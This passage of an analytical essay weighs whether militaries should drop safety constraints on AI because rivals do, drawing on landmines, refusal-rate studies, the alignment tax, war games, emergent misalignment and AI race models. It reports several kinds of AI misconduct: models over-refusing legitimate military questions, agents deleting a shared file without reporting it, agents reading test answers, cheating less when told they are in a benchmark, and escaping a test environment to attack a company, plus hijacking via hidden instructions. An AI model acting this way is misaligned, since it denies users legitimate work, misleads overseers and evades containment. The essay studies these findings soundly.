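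Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* reports that Poland was consulting manufacturers in July about orders for millions of anti-personnel mines. The Baltic states have included such mines in plans for a defensive belt along their borders, and they too plan to use them only if fighting starts.

Finland's decision to reintroduce landmines has created a problem with Sweden even before the mines have arrived. Sweden still belongs to the treaty and interprets it strictly, so its forces cannot plan or operate alongside Finnish mines, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026). Swedish soldiers are among those most likely to fight beside Finns. The two governments can probably work around this, for instance by assigning their forces separate areas,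 but that makes joint defence more complicated.

The wider treaty has survived so far. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that three countries joined while the five were leaving, and that 162 are now bound by it. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, but half of those casualties were in Myanmar and Syria. Finland has not yet bought its mines, so they cannot have contributed to the increase.

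Anti-personnel mines are the strongest modern case for matching a rival. Russia uses them and has invaded a neighbour, and they would mainly help a defender on its own soil. The countries that dropped the constraint also accept much of the danger to civilians themselves, and Finland's lawmakers approved the change by a large majority. Even so, nobody knows whether it will work. If Russia never attacks, it will be hard to tell whether the mines deterred it. Nor has anyone publicly tested whether anti-personnel mines add much to anti-vehicle mines and drones. The Finnish army could test part of this in exercises by timing how long engineers take to cross anti-vehicle minefields with and without anti-personnel mines under simulated drone attack.

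### Four features that affect whether matching helps

| | Gas | Germ weapons | Landmines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the weapon give a lasting advantage? | No, masks and imitation reduced it | None is known | Possibly to a defender |
| Did it endanger its user? | Yes, when the wind turned | Yes, as at Sverdlovsk | Yes, both soldiers and civilians |
| Was another response available? | Partly, in masks | Yes, vaccines and nuclear deterrence | Partly, in anti-vehicle mines and drones |
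| Could restraint be restored? | Largely, in Europe after 1925 | Only partly | Legally yes, but old mines remain |

An army that drops a constraint on AI may keep its advantage for even less time than Germany did in 1915. The British needed five months to manufacture chlorine and train men to release it. If a rival's drones can already find targets alone, its commanders can stop requiring an operator's approval by changing an order. But a brief advantage can be enough for an army ready to exploit it, as the Germans at Ypres were not. The comparison is also less reliable for AI research, where the lead could grow. A model trained sooner because its developer skipped a test might help build its successor, whereas chlorine did not help chemists invent the next gas.

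The danger to the user carries over best to AI, at least for rules on testing. In 2003 an allied Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, and a model that escapes its developer's control endangers the developer's country too. Other constraints mainly protect people besides the user. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected American citizens, and removing it would not have made any weapon more likely to hit American troops. How well a constraint on AI compares with the rules on gas therefore depends on whom it protects.

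There are also ways to respond to a rival's AI without matching it, though they vary more. An army can jam a drone's radio link or shoot the drone down, whether a person or software chose its target. Against a large swarm, however, the best defence may itself have to fire automatically, which would partly match the rival. Nuclear weapons are little help, since no president could credibly threaten a nuclear strike over a lost drone battle.

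The approach that European armies took to gas after 1939 is more promising. A government could build drones able to attack on their own, test them thoroughly and keep an operator in charge unless the enemy removed its own operators. But as with the Soviet germ programme, it would be hard to tell what the enemy had done. Soldiers notice a gas attack at once, whereas the wreckage of a drone seldom reveals whether a person or software picked its target. Diplomats discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons therefore cannot rely on the assumption, common in simple models of retaliation, that each side can see what the other did.

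Some constraints on AI would be easy to restore, and others would be impossible. The Pentagon could put a use limit back into a contract or restore a human-control rule by order, if it still wanted to. Its influence abroad might take longer to recover. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, contrasts Finland's mine plans with its support for international controls on AI. The two positions are consistent if Finland wants rules that Russia would also have to follow, but Finnish diplomats will have to explain that.

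Physical stocks and published software last longer than policies. Mikkonen says a mine can be stored for over 50 years. A government can destroy its own stock, though, as Finland did by 2015. A company that publishes a model without refusals can train refusals into the next version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

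## What safety constraints cost in capability

Premise 2 of the adversary argument is that a constraint makes one's own side less capable or slower. Estimates of regulation's burden on AI developers rest largely on guesswork. Researchers can more easily measure what a model loses from safety training, by counting how often it declines reasonable requests and comparing its test scores before and after.

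The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a system that would rarely refuse requests. Two studies published in 2026 estimated how often models refuse military questions. One found refusal rates as high as 98 per cent, and the other found none above 2 per cent.

### Two tests of military refusals

EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for the military, had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers often ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. The main author had spent 20 years in the special forces. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions. The public models answered between 1.5 and 66.7 per cent of them.

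| Model | Developer's country | Answered (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 66.7 | 25.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | US | 58.1 | 41.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | US | 46.6 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | US | 42.4 | 54.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | China | 28.5 | 64.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 22.3 | 73.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | US | 16.6 | 83.3 |
| MiniMax M2 | China | 8.7 | 69.7 |
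| GPT-5.2 | US | 4.2 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | US | 1.5 | 97.3 |

MiniMax M2 gave vague replies or changed the subject on 21 per cent of the remaining questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank response to 13 per cent, probably because of a separate filter that Anthropic could switch off for a military customer.

A question counted as answered as long as the model did not decline. The researchers searched each response for phrases such as "I can't" and had another model judge the responses that contained one. They did not check whether the answers to these questions were correct, so DeepSeek R1 may have been more willing than GPT-5.2 without being more useful.

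Three of the four Chinese models refused most of the questions. On average, the Chinese models answered 32 per cent and the other 27 public models answered 26 per cent, a small difference given how much models from the same country vary. An American officer frustrated by refusals might have found Kimi just as frustrating. The Chinese army can retrain Kimi, but the Pentagon can also ask its suppliers to retrain their models.

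*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, military ethics and the rules for using force. The models refused almost none of them. One question concerns an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and if the unit takes feasible precautions.

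The 21 models refused 33 times in almost 11,000 attempts, or 0.3 per cent. Fifteen of them never refused. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused most often, on nine questions, or 1.7 per cent.

EdgeRunner chose questions likely to provoke refusals, while Johns and her co-authors removed violent content so that alarming words would not trigger refusals. Choosing option A, B or C also requires a model to provide less information than writing out an explanation of how terrorists operate.

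A model's refusal rate means little without a description of the questions. GPT-5 Mini refused 95 per cent of the veterans' questions but none of the questions in ARMOR 2025, where it scored 94 per cent. DeepSeek R1 answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model but had the second-highest refusal rate in ARMOR 2025.

### How often would a soldier meet a refusal?

Neither study measured how often models refuse in everyday military work. Suppose one in 20 of a soldier's questions resembles the veterans' set, and the models refuse nothing else. GPT-5.2 would then refuse about 4.8 per cent of all questions, and DeepSeek R1 about 1.3 per cent. If the share were one in 200, the figures would be roughly 0.5 and 0.1 per cent. The Pentagon could find the true share by sampling requests from GenAI.mil, its platform for all staff, but it does not appear to have published such a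 count.

The average could also hide the refusals that matter most. A clerk whose question is refused can rephrase it or look up the answer, but a soldier in the field with a single model on a disconnected laptop may have no other source. As FitzGerald and colleagues point out, military action is violent, and soldiers need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. They are right that a model that refuses to discuss those tactics is a poor tool for soldiers.

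Johns and colleagues also worry that refusals cluster in important subjects. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about when a unit may fire, apparently because of words such as "engage". There were only 33 refusals in total, so the evidence for this clustering is weak. Their breakdown by subject also needs checking, because they report that DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories when it refused only seven questions.

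Wrong answers were much more common than refusals in ARMOR 2025. Average accuracy ranged from 81 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Qwen 3 Next 80B, which refused most often, gave about nine wrong answers for every refusal. A wrong answer about whether an attack is lawful can do more damage than a refusal, because a soldier may act on it.

### Training a model for soldiers

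Teaching a model about military subjects does not necessarily stop it from refusing to answer. EdgeRunner built one of its military models on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and both the original and the military version answered 3 per cent of the veterans' questions. Another EdgeRunner model, built on a model from the French company Mistral, answered 64 per cent.

Removing refusals from a finished model so that it would answer more requests also made it worse at other military tasks. Its scores on those tasks fell by about 2 per cent when the removal was partial and about 14 per cent when it was nearly complete.

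FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that developers should specialise models for military use from an earlier stage of training, and leave out the safety examples that teach a model to refuse soldiers' legitimate questions. They want to keep many other safety behaviours, remove only those that prevent soldiers from carrying out a mission, and keep the finished models under tight security. EdgeRunner sells military models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its results support specialised training.

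Their stated aim of zero refusals goes too far, since an army would still want its model to guard secrets and presumably to refuse to plan the killing of prisoners. Johns and colleagues propose the better goal of training models to tell lawful requests from prohibited ones. That would narrow the constraint, which is one of the alternatives that must be ruled out for premise 4 of the adversary argument to hold. It would be worth doing even if no rival had AI.

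### The alignment tax

A model could answer every legitimate request and still have become worse at its work because of safety training. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, or the safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it for reasoning as:

tax = max(0, *J*₀ − *J*₁)

Here *J*₀ is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks before safety training, and *J*₁ is its average score afterwards. If the average falls from 65 to 62, the tax is 3 points. If it rises, the tax is zero.

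*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea that safety constraints reduce capability to 2021 work by Amanda Askell and colleagues. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the test scores of small models but slightly raised those of larger ones. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Yong Lin and colleagues later found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Their best remedy, blending the models from before and after the training, still left a slight loss.

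The question became more pressing when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on an ordinary Chinese chat model. The reasoning training had raised its average score on mathematics and science tests from 41 to 63 per cent, but the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully had also risen, from 17 to 60 per cent.

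The researchers then trained the model on 1,000 examples of refusals. When the examples contained a short, fixed thought before the refusal, the model almost stopped giving harmful answers, but its reasoning score fell by 31 points, to below its level before the reasoning training. When the examples contained long reasoning before the refusal, the score fell by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31 per cent of the harmful questions.

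This is good evidence that crude safety training can ruin a reasoning model. Training on the short refusals took ten minutes on eight chips and included no reasoning problems to preserve the model's reasoning ability. Some of the "harmful" questions were also mild, such as one asking what the f-word is in Spanish.

### Smaller losses, more false refusals

Sun and colleagues mixed safety examples with mathematics, programming and other problems, and adjusted the training whenever the two conflicted. Each training step changes a model's internal settings slightly. Suppose a step that improves safety would lower one setting by 1 and raise another by 3, but reasoning improves when the first setting goes up. Their method cancels the first change and keeps the second. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation assumes each step is small.

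| Model and safety training | Reasoning or general score | Safety result |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, short refusals (Huang and colleagues) | 63.4 → 32.5 | Harmful answers: 60% → 1% |
| s1.1-32B, reasoned refusals (Huang and colleagues) | 63.4 → 56.3 | Harmful answers: 60% → 31% |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B, SAVeR² (Sun and colleagues) | 65.5 → 64.8 | Safety score: 44 → 93 |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B, SAVeR² (Sun and colleagues) | 73.4 → 73.8 | Safety score: 66 → 94 |

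The two groups used different tests, so their scores are not directly comparable. Within the second study, however, the method of safety training mattered. Alpha-Align, an alternative method, lowered the 14B model's score by 9 points, while SAVeR² did not lower it on average. An official who learns that safety training made a model worse should ask whether a better method would have avoided the loss before concluding that the model needs less safety training.

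Some losses don't show in the averages. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, so SAVeR² did not eliminate the tax. Some of the gains are also probably noise. The smallest model improved on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 3.3 points, which is one problem out of 30.

The more serious drawback was false refusals. Sun and colleagues tested the 7B model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It wrongly refused 4.7 per cent of them before safety training and 47.7 per cent after. Adding harmless requests to the training cut this to 22.3 per cent, while the safety score in that comparison fell from 99 to 96. The reasoning scores in the table seem to be for the version that wrongly refused 47.7 per cent, and the main results do not include reasoning scores for the improved version.

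So a developer can largely protect a model's ability to reason and still make it less useful to soldiers, whose legitimate questions often look harmful. A single "capability" score would not show this. The false-refusal tests contain only suspicious-looking requests, so the 22 per cent figure, like EdgeRunner's, would be much lower in ordinary use.

Almost all of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, whose score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. That suggests safety training reduces large models' capability only slightly, but it is one test of one model. No leading American developer appears to have published a full comparison of a frontier model with and without its safety training, so the reduction in the models the Pentagon uses is unknown.

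### War games

If constraints only made models worse at their work, less constrained models should give better military advice. War games are one way to test this. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. Each turn, the models chose from actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack.

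All five models escalated at times, often by building up arms, and in rare cases some used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or behave safely, was the most erratic. It chose the most violent actions much more often than the others and sometimes gave bizarre reasons for them.

The comparison cannot show whether safety training made the other models better advisers, because OpenAI had not trained GPT-4-Base to be an assistant either. GPT-4-Base may have been continuing a story about a war, while the other models were responding as advisers to a government. No army would deploy a model without assistant training as an adviser.

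Safety training also doesn't reliably make a model cautious. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed on strategy, but the models could be more aggressive and were strongly affected by changes to the scenario. In a 2026 study of simulated nuclear crises, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game, although all three developers train their models for safety.

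These results undermine an assumption common to both sides of the argument, that a model's refusals make it more cautious in strategy. A model that refuses to explain a weapon to a private user may still recommend a nuclear strike in a game, so loosening its refusals would not obviously make it bolder, and keeping them would not make it prudent. A model may also recognise that the games have no real victims. The results do show that an army needs to test a model's strategic judgement separately from its refusals.

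Rivera and colleagues also warned that officers might come to rely on a model's recommendations and carry them out with little thought. The model would then make the decision in practice, even though an officer formally made it, as happened in 2003 when the Patriot crew trusted their system's mistake. Good advice becomes more important in that case, even if a rule requires human control.

### When narrow training spreads

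Training a model to do one harmful thing can change how it behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none.

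Training a military model on deception or attacks could have unintended effects. A model that learned to mislead an enemy might also begin to mislead its own officers. Its developers might not notice, because the model would perform as intended on the task they were watching.

But Betley and colleagues ran two comparisons that make the finding less alarming for the military. They trained another copy on the same insecure code, but this time the user had requested it for a computer security class, and the bad behaviour did not spread. They also trained a model to comply with harmful requests, and it rarely gave alarming answers to the unrelated questions. The danger therefore seems to come from teaching a model to betray the person it is working for, rather than from teaching it to refuse less.

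A military developer could apply this by stating in training that an authorised commander has asked for the deception and that the target is an enemy. The developer would still need to test how the model behaves towards its own side, because a result from insecure code may not hold for battlefield deception.

Learned cheating can spread in a similar way. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. In an Anthropic experiment from November 2025, most of this spread disappeared when the training instructions said cheating was acceptable. As with the insecure code, the model's understanding of what its user wanted seemed to matter more than the act itself.

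A developer who hurries to match a rival might skip the checks that catch cheating during training, and would then risk producing a model that cheats its users. Counting only the days saved would leave out that risk.

### Agents that cheat

An AI agent cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing it properly, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In one scenario, described by Faisal, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

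GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The four open models cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot and the American company Nvidia among the developers of these open models.

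An army would prefer the agent that cheats less. A logistics agent that falsely reports an ammunition delivery endangers the unit waiting for it. Training a model not to cheat is therefore a constraint that increases its military value. These figures fit CNAS's argument that the advantage goes to whoever can rely on their systems.

The figures do not show, however, that more constrained models cheat less in general. Comparing them with EdgeRunner's results reveals no simple relationship:

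| Developer | Veterans' questions answered | Runs in which agents cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.5–12.5% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Anthropic | 39–47% | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2), 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Google (Gemini only) | 38–42% | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 17–58% | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The results are weak evidence that strictness produces honesty. OpenAI's models refused the most military questions and cheated least, but Anthropic's models answered about as many of the questions as Google's and cheated less. The two columns also cover different models, released months apart. Google's models differ from each other by more than 50 points, and a difference in company policy is unlikely to explain that. They also differ in size, age and training, and nobody outside Google can say how much each contributed.

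The differences near the top may also be partly due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, the same as Fable 5.2, but Faisal reports that its plausible range was 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, and it has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

A low rate of cheating in a test may not carry over to real work if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent when a line added to the task told it that it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1. The post calls these results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative, but they are a reason to test military agents on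 tasks that look exactly like their normal duties.

In July 2026, by Faisal's account, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's later models had low rates and came top of Gray Swan's ranking, but the incident is still an argument for stronger containment.

### Cheating can look like capability

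Cheating also distorts the test scores that people use to measure how much constraints reduce capability. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, reports how 22 models did on a test of hacking skills. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from files on the test system.

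If a developer trained one of these models never to cheat, its score might fall from 41.5 towards 26.1, but it would be no worse at hacking. An observer could report an alignment tax of 15 points, though the lost points would not matter to a cyber unit, which cannot look up the solution when it attacks a real enemy network. The actual drop would probably be smaller, since a model that couldn't cheat might solve some of the tasks honestly.

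The strictest instructions not to cheat cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but Kouremetis found that they increased cheating in four of the models. Every frontier model that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute treats its figures as minimums because its detection program may miss some cases. It also warns that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often.

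### Resistance to an enemy's instructions

Another form of safety training helps directly against an adversary. Developers can train an agent to ignore instructions an enemy has hidden in captured documents and obey only its user.

Gray Swan also tested how easily models can be hijacked. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, reports that across 15 attacks the chance of hijacking was 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Open models did markedly worse than closed ones.

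The ranking differs from the one for cheating, where Google's models did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so a single label such as "constrained" or "safe" is of little use to a buyer. An officer choosing a model to summarise captured documents should care more about hijacking than about refusals, while one choosing a model to teach bomb disposal might care more about refusals.

The Pentagon could directly measure how much safety constraints reduce a model's capability by asking a supplier for two versions of one model that differ only in their safety training. Officers would give both versions the same work, without saying which was which, and hide hostile instructions in some of the documents. They would then count refusals, wrong answers, cheating and the times each version followed the hidden instructions. No such comparison appears to be public.

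## When a rival's recklessness makes it rational to match it

A constraint that lowers a side's chance of winning can still be worth keeping if dropping it makes a disaster likely enough. According to the adversary argument, this calculation changes when a rival drops the constraint. That is sometimes true, and an invented example shows when.

### Two rivals and a prize

Two rivals compete for a prize worth 100. If both keep a constraint, such as six months of testing, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 50. If only one side drops it, that side's chance rises to 60 per cent and its rival's falls to 40. If both drop it, their chances are even again.

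Each side that drops the constraint also adds a probability *p* of an accident that costs both sides 200, such as a war that starts by mistake. At 4 per cent, one reckless side costs everyone 8 on average, and two cost everyone 16. Either side can then expect the following:

| Accident risk (*p*) | Both keep it | This side alone drops it | Its rival alone drops it | Both drop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
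| 4% | 50 | 52 | 32 | 34 |
| 6% | 50 | 48 | 28 | 26 |

At 4 per cent, a side gains 2 points by dropping the constraint, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it and end up with 34 points each instead of 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

At 6 per cent, a side that drops the constraint loses 2 points whatever its rival does. If the rival drops it anyway, the careful side's score falls from 50 to 28, and matching the rival would lower it further, to 26.

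The threshold is 5 per cent, where the 10 points a side gains from a better chance of winning equal the 200*p* it loses to accidents. Neither amount depends on the rival's choice, so here the rival's recklessness alone gives no reason to match it. At 4 per cent, a government has a reason to drop the constraint, but it would have the same reason if its rival were careful.

### When being left behind costs extra

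Now suppose a side loses another 10 if it keeps the constraint while its rival drops it, because the rival can then threaten it. At an accident risk of 8 per cent, if the rival keeps the constraint, a side gets 50 by keeping it and 44 by dropping it. If the rival drops the constraint, the side gets 14 by keeping it and 18 by dropping it. Each side now does best by matching its rival's choice.

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each will go after a hare instead if he expects the other to leave. With these numbers, the game is a stag hunt when the accident risk is between 5 and 10 per cent. Below 5 per cent it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 per cent each side should keep the constraint whatever the other does.

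In a stag hunt the adversary argument is valid, because a side's best choice depends on what its rival does. But a side rarely knows what its rival is doing. At 8 per cent, keeping the constraint gains 6 points if the rival also keeps it and loses 4 if the rival doesn't, so it is worth keeping if the chance that the rival keeps it is above 40 per cent. At 6 per cent, that chance would have to be above 80 per cent.

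Verification helps here because fear of the other side is the only reason to drop the constraint. If inspectors raise a government's confidence that its rival is keeping the constraint from 30 to 60 per cent, the government's best choice changes to keeping it too, without any threat or penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government would still gain 2 points by dropping the constraint even if inspectors proved that its rival was keeping it. An agreement would therefore also need a penalty larger than 2 points, or enough future dealings that cheating would lose more than it gained.

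NIPP (2026), a defence think tank, doubts that China would honour such agreements. It says China takes the benefits of trade deals and uses its power to stop other countries from enforcing them. That is a good reason to distrust a promise that China would gain by breaking. It matters less in a stag hunt, where a player does 6 points worse by cheating a partner who keeps its word. But American officials would have to be confident that Chinese leaders saw the payoffs that way.

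### Does a second reckless side add to the danger?

The example assumes that each reckless side adds its own risk of an accident. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries choosing whether to speed up work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people on most economic and military tasks. They assume instead that if either country speeds up, both suffer a shared harm, and that this harm is no greater if both do.

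With a shared cost of 16 and the same prize and odds as before, a country whose rival has sped up can expect 24 points if it holds back and 34 if it speeds up too. Speeding up therefore gains it 10 points, however large the shared cost. If the advantage of being first outweighs that cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If not, both countries are willing to hold back, but only if each trusts the other to do the same.

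*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, reaches a similar result for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If disaster is *k* times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + *k*), or 10 per cent if *k* is nine. The author adds that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, restraint can be best whatever the rival does.

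How much matching a reckless rival adds to the danger depends on which constraint is dropped. If two armies field badly tested drones, either army's drones could shoot down an airliner, so the second army adds to the danger. But if the first superintelligence determines everything that follows, a reckless rival has already created much of the danger, and matching it mainly changes who builds the first one.

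Even then, a careful side that wins may prevent the disaster. Suppose that only the winner can cause the accident, and only if it dropped the constraint. With the original prize and odds, and no extra loss for being left behind, a side should drop the constraint first only if a reckless winner's accident risk is below about 8.3 per cent, but it should match a reckless rival if that risk is anywhere up to 12.5 per cent. The rival's recklessness is therefore a reason to drop the constraint only in the narrow range between those two figures.

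### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later ones build on. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

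A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 nobody minds who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing to a safe winner is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability matters more than skimping on safety.

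If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, all *n* of them choose a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. More enmity or more teams can therefore make the race more dangerous. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, two teams would take full precautions, while five would accept a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

The surprising result is about information. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

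| What each team knows | Bitter rivals, skill matters a lot (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | Milder rivals, skill matters little (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A leading team that knows the size of its lead can work out how careful it can be and still win. If bitter rivals know that the leader is ahead by 0.3, the leader sets its safety at 0.3, just low enough that the other team could not win even by abandoning every precaution. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, but in this model it is always safest if they know no one's capability, including their own.

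This is consistent with the case for verification, because Armstrong and colleagues studied what teams know about each other's capability, whereas inspectors in a stag hunt report whether a rival is keeping a constraint. The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, since an inspector who watches a model being tested may also learn how capable it is.

### How bad would a disaster have to be?

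*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can regard a catastrophe as worse than defeat. Each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make its work safe. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The thresholds below, calculated from the paper's formulas, are for evenly matched rivals who are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. They express the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

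| Winner's advantage | Race regardless | Do what the rival does | Pause regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the loser gets nothing) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.7 (the loser gets 0.3 if the winner's AI is safe) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

Matching is therefore rational over a wide range of conditions, but a leader has less reason to match. Suppose that, in the winner-takes-all case, a state would have a 90 per cent chance of winning if both sides made the same choice. If a catastrophe would be between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as a safe win would be good, that state should pause even though its weaker rival will race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It is relevant to the United States if American officials are right that their country leads.

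A state that "pauses" in this model can still win the race, so "pausing" means developing AI slowly and carefully. The authors also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, though their evidence includes President Biden's since-rescinded executive order. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

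Other models give bleaker results. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a higher risk of catastrophe widens the "suicide region" instead of deterring rivals. In this region, they deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss. The winner is assumed to get nearly all the benefits while everyone shares the catastrophe, so waiting is worth little. In the same model, verification slows the race during development but can make the final stage, when one side might break out, less stable.

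*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that both sides will cut alignment to the minimum if they care more about being ahead than being safe. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes risks that build up over time.

The number of competitors matters in newer work too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) divide a fixed pool of resources among companies that must choose between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, more of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number, the companies race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

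### What players did in an experiment

People may match a rival's recklessness whether or not doing so is rational. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people recruited online play a game between pairs of companies. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The company that got furthest won a prize.

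A winner who had played unsafely could lose everything. The chance rose in proportion to the share of rounds they had played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a 60 per cent maximum, for example, a winner who had played unsafely in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but the rival's last move did. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also took more risks.

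Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns are less certain than a confirmed prediction would be. They also don't prove that one player's move caused the next. The experiment put all the risk on the careless player, so it doesn't represent an accident that hurts both countries. Still, it suggests that making recklessness more dangerous may not be enough to stop people from copying a reckless rival, especially when they are losing.

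### The security dilemma

A state that arms for its own defence can look as if it is preparing to attack. Its rival arms in response, and both end up less safe. This is the security dilemma. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that the dilemma is less severe, and cooperation easier, when being exploited does a state little harm, when defence has the advantage over attack, and when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

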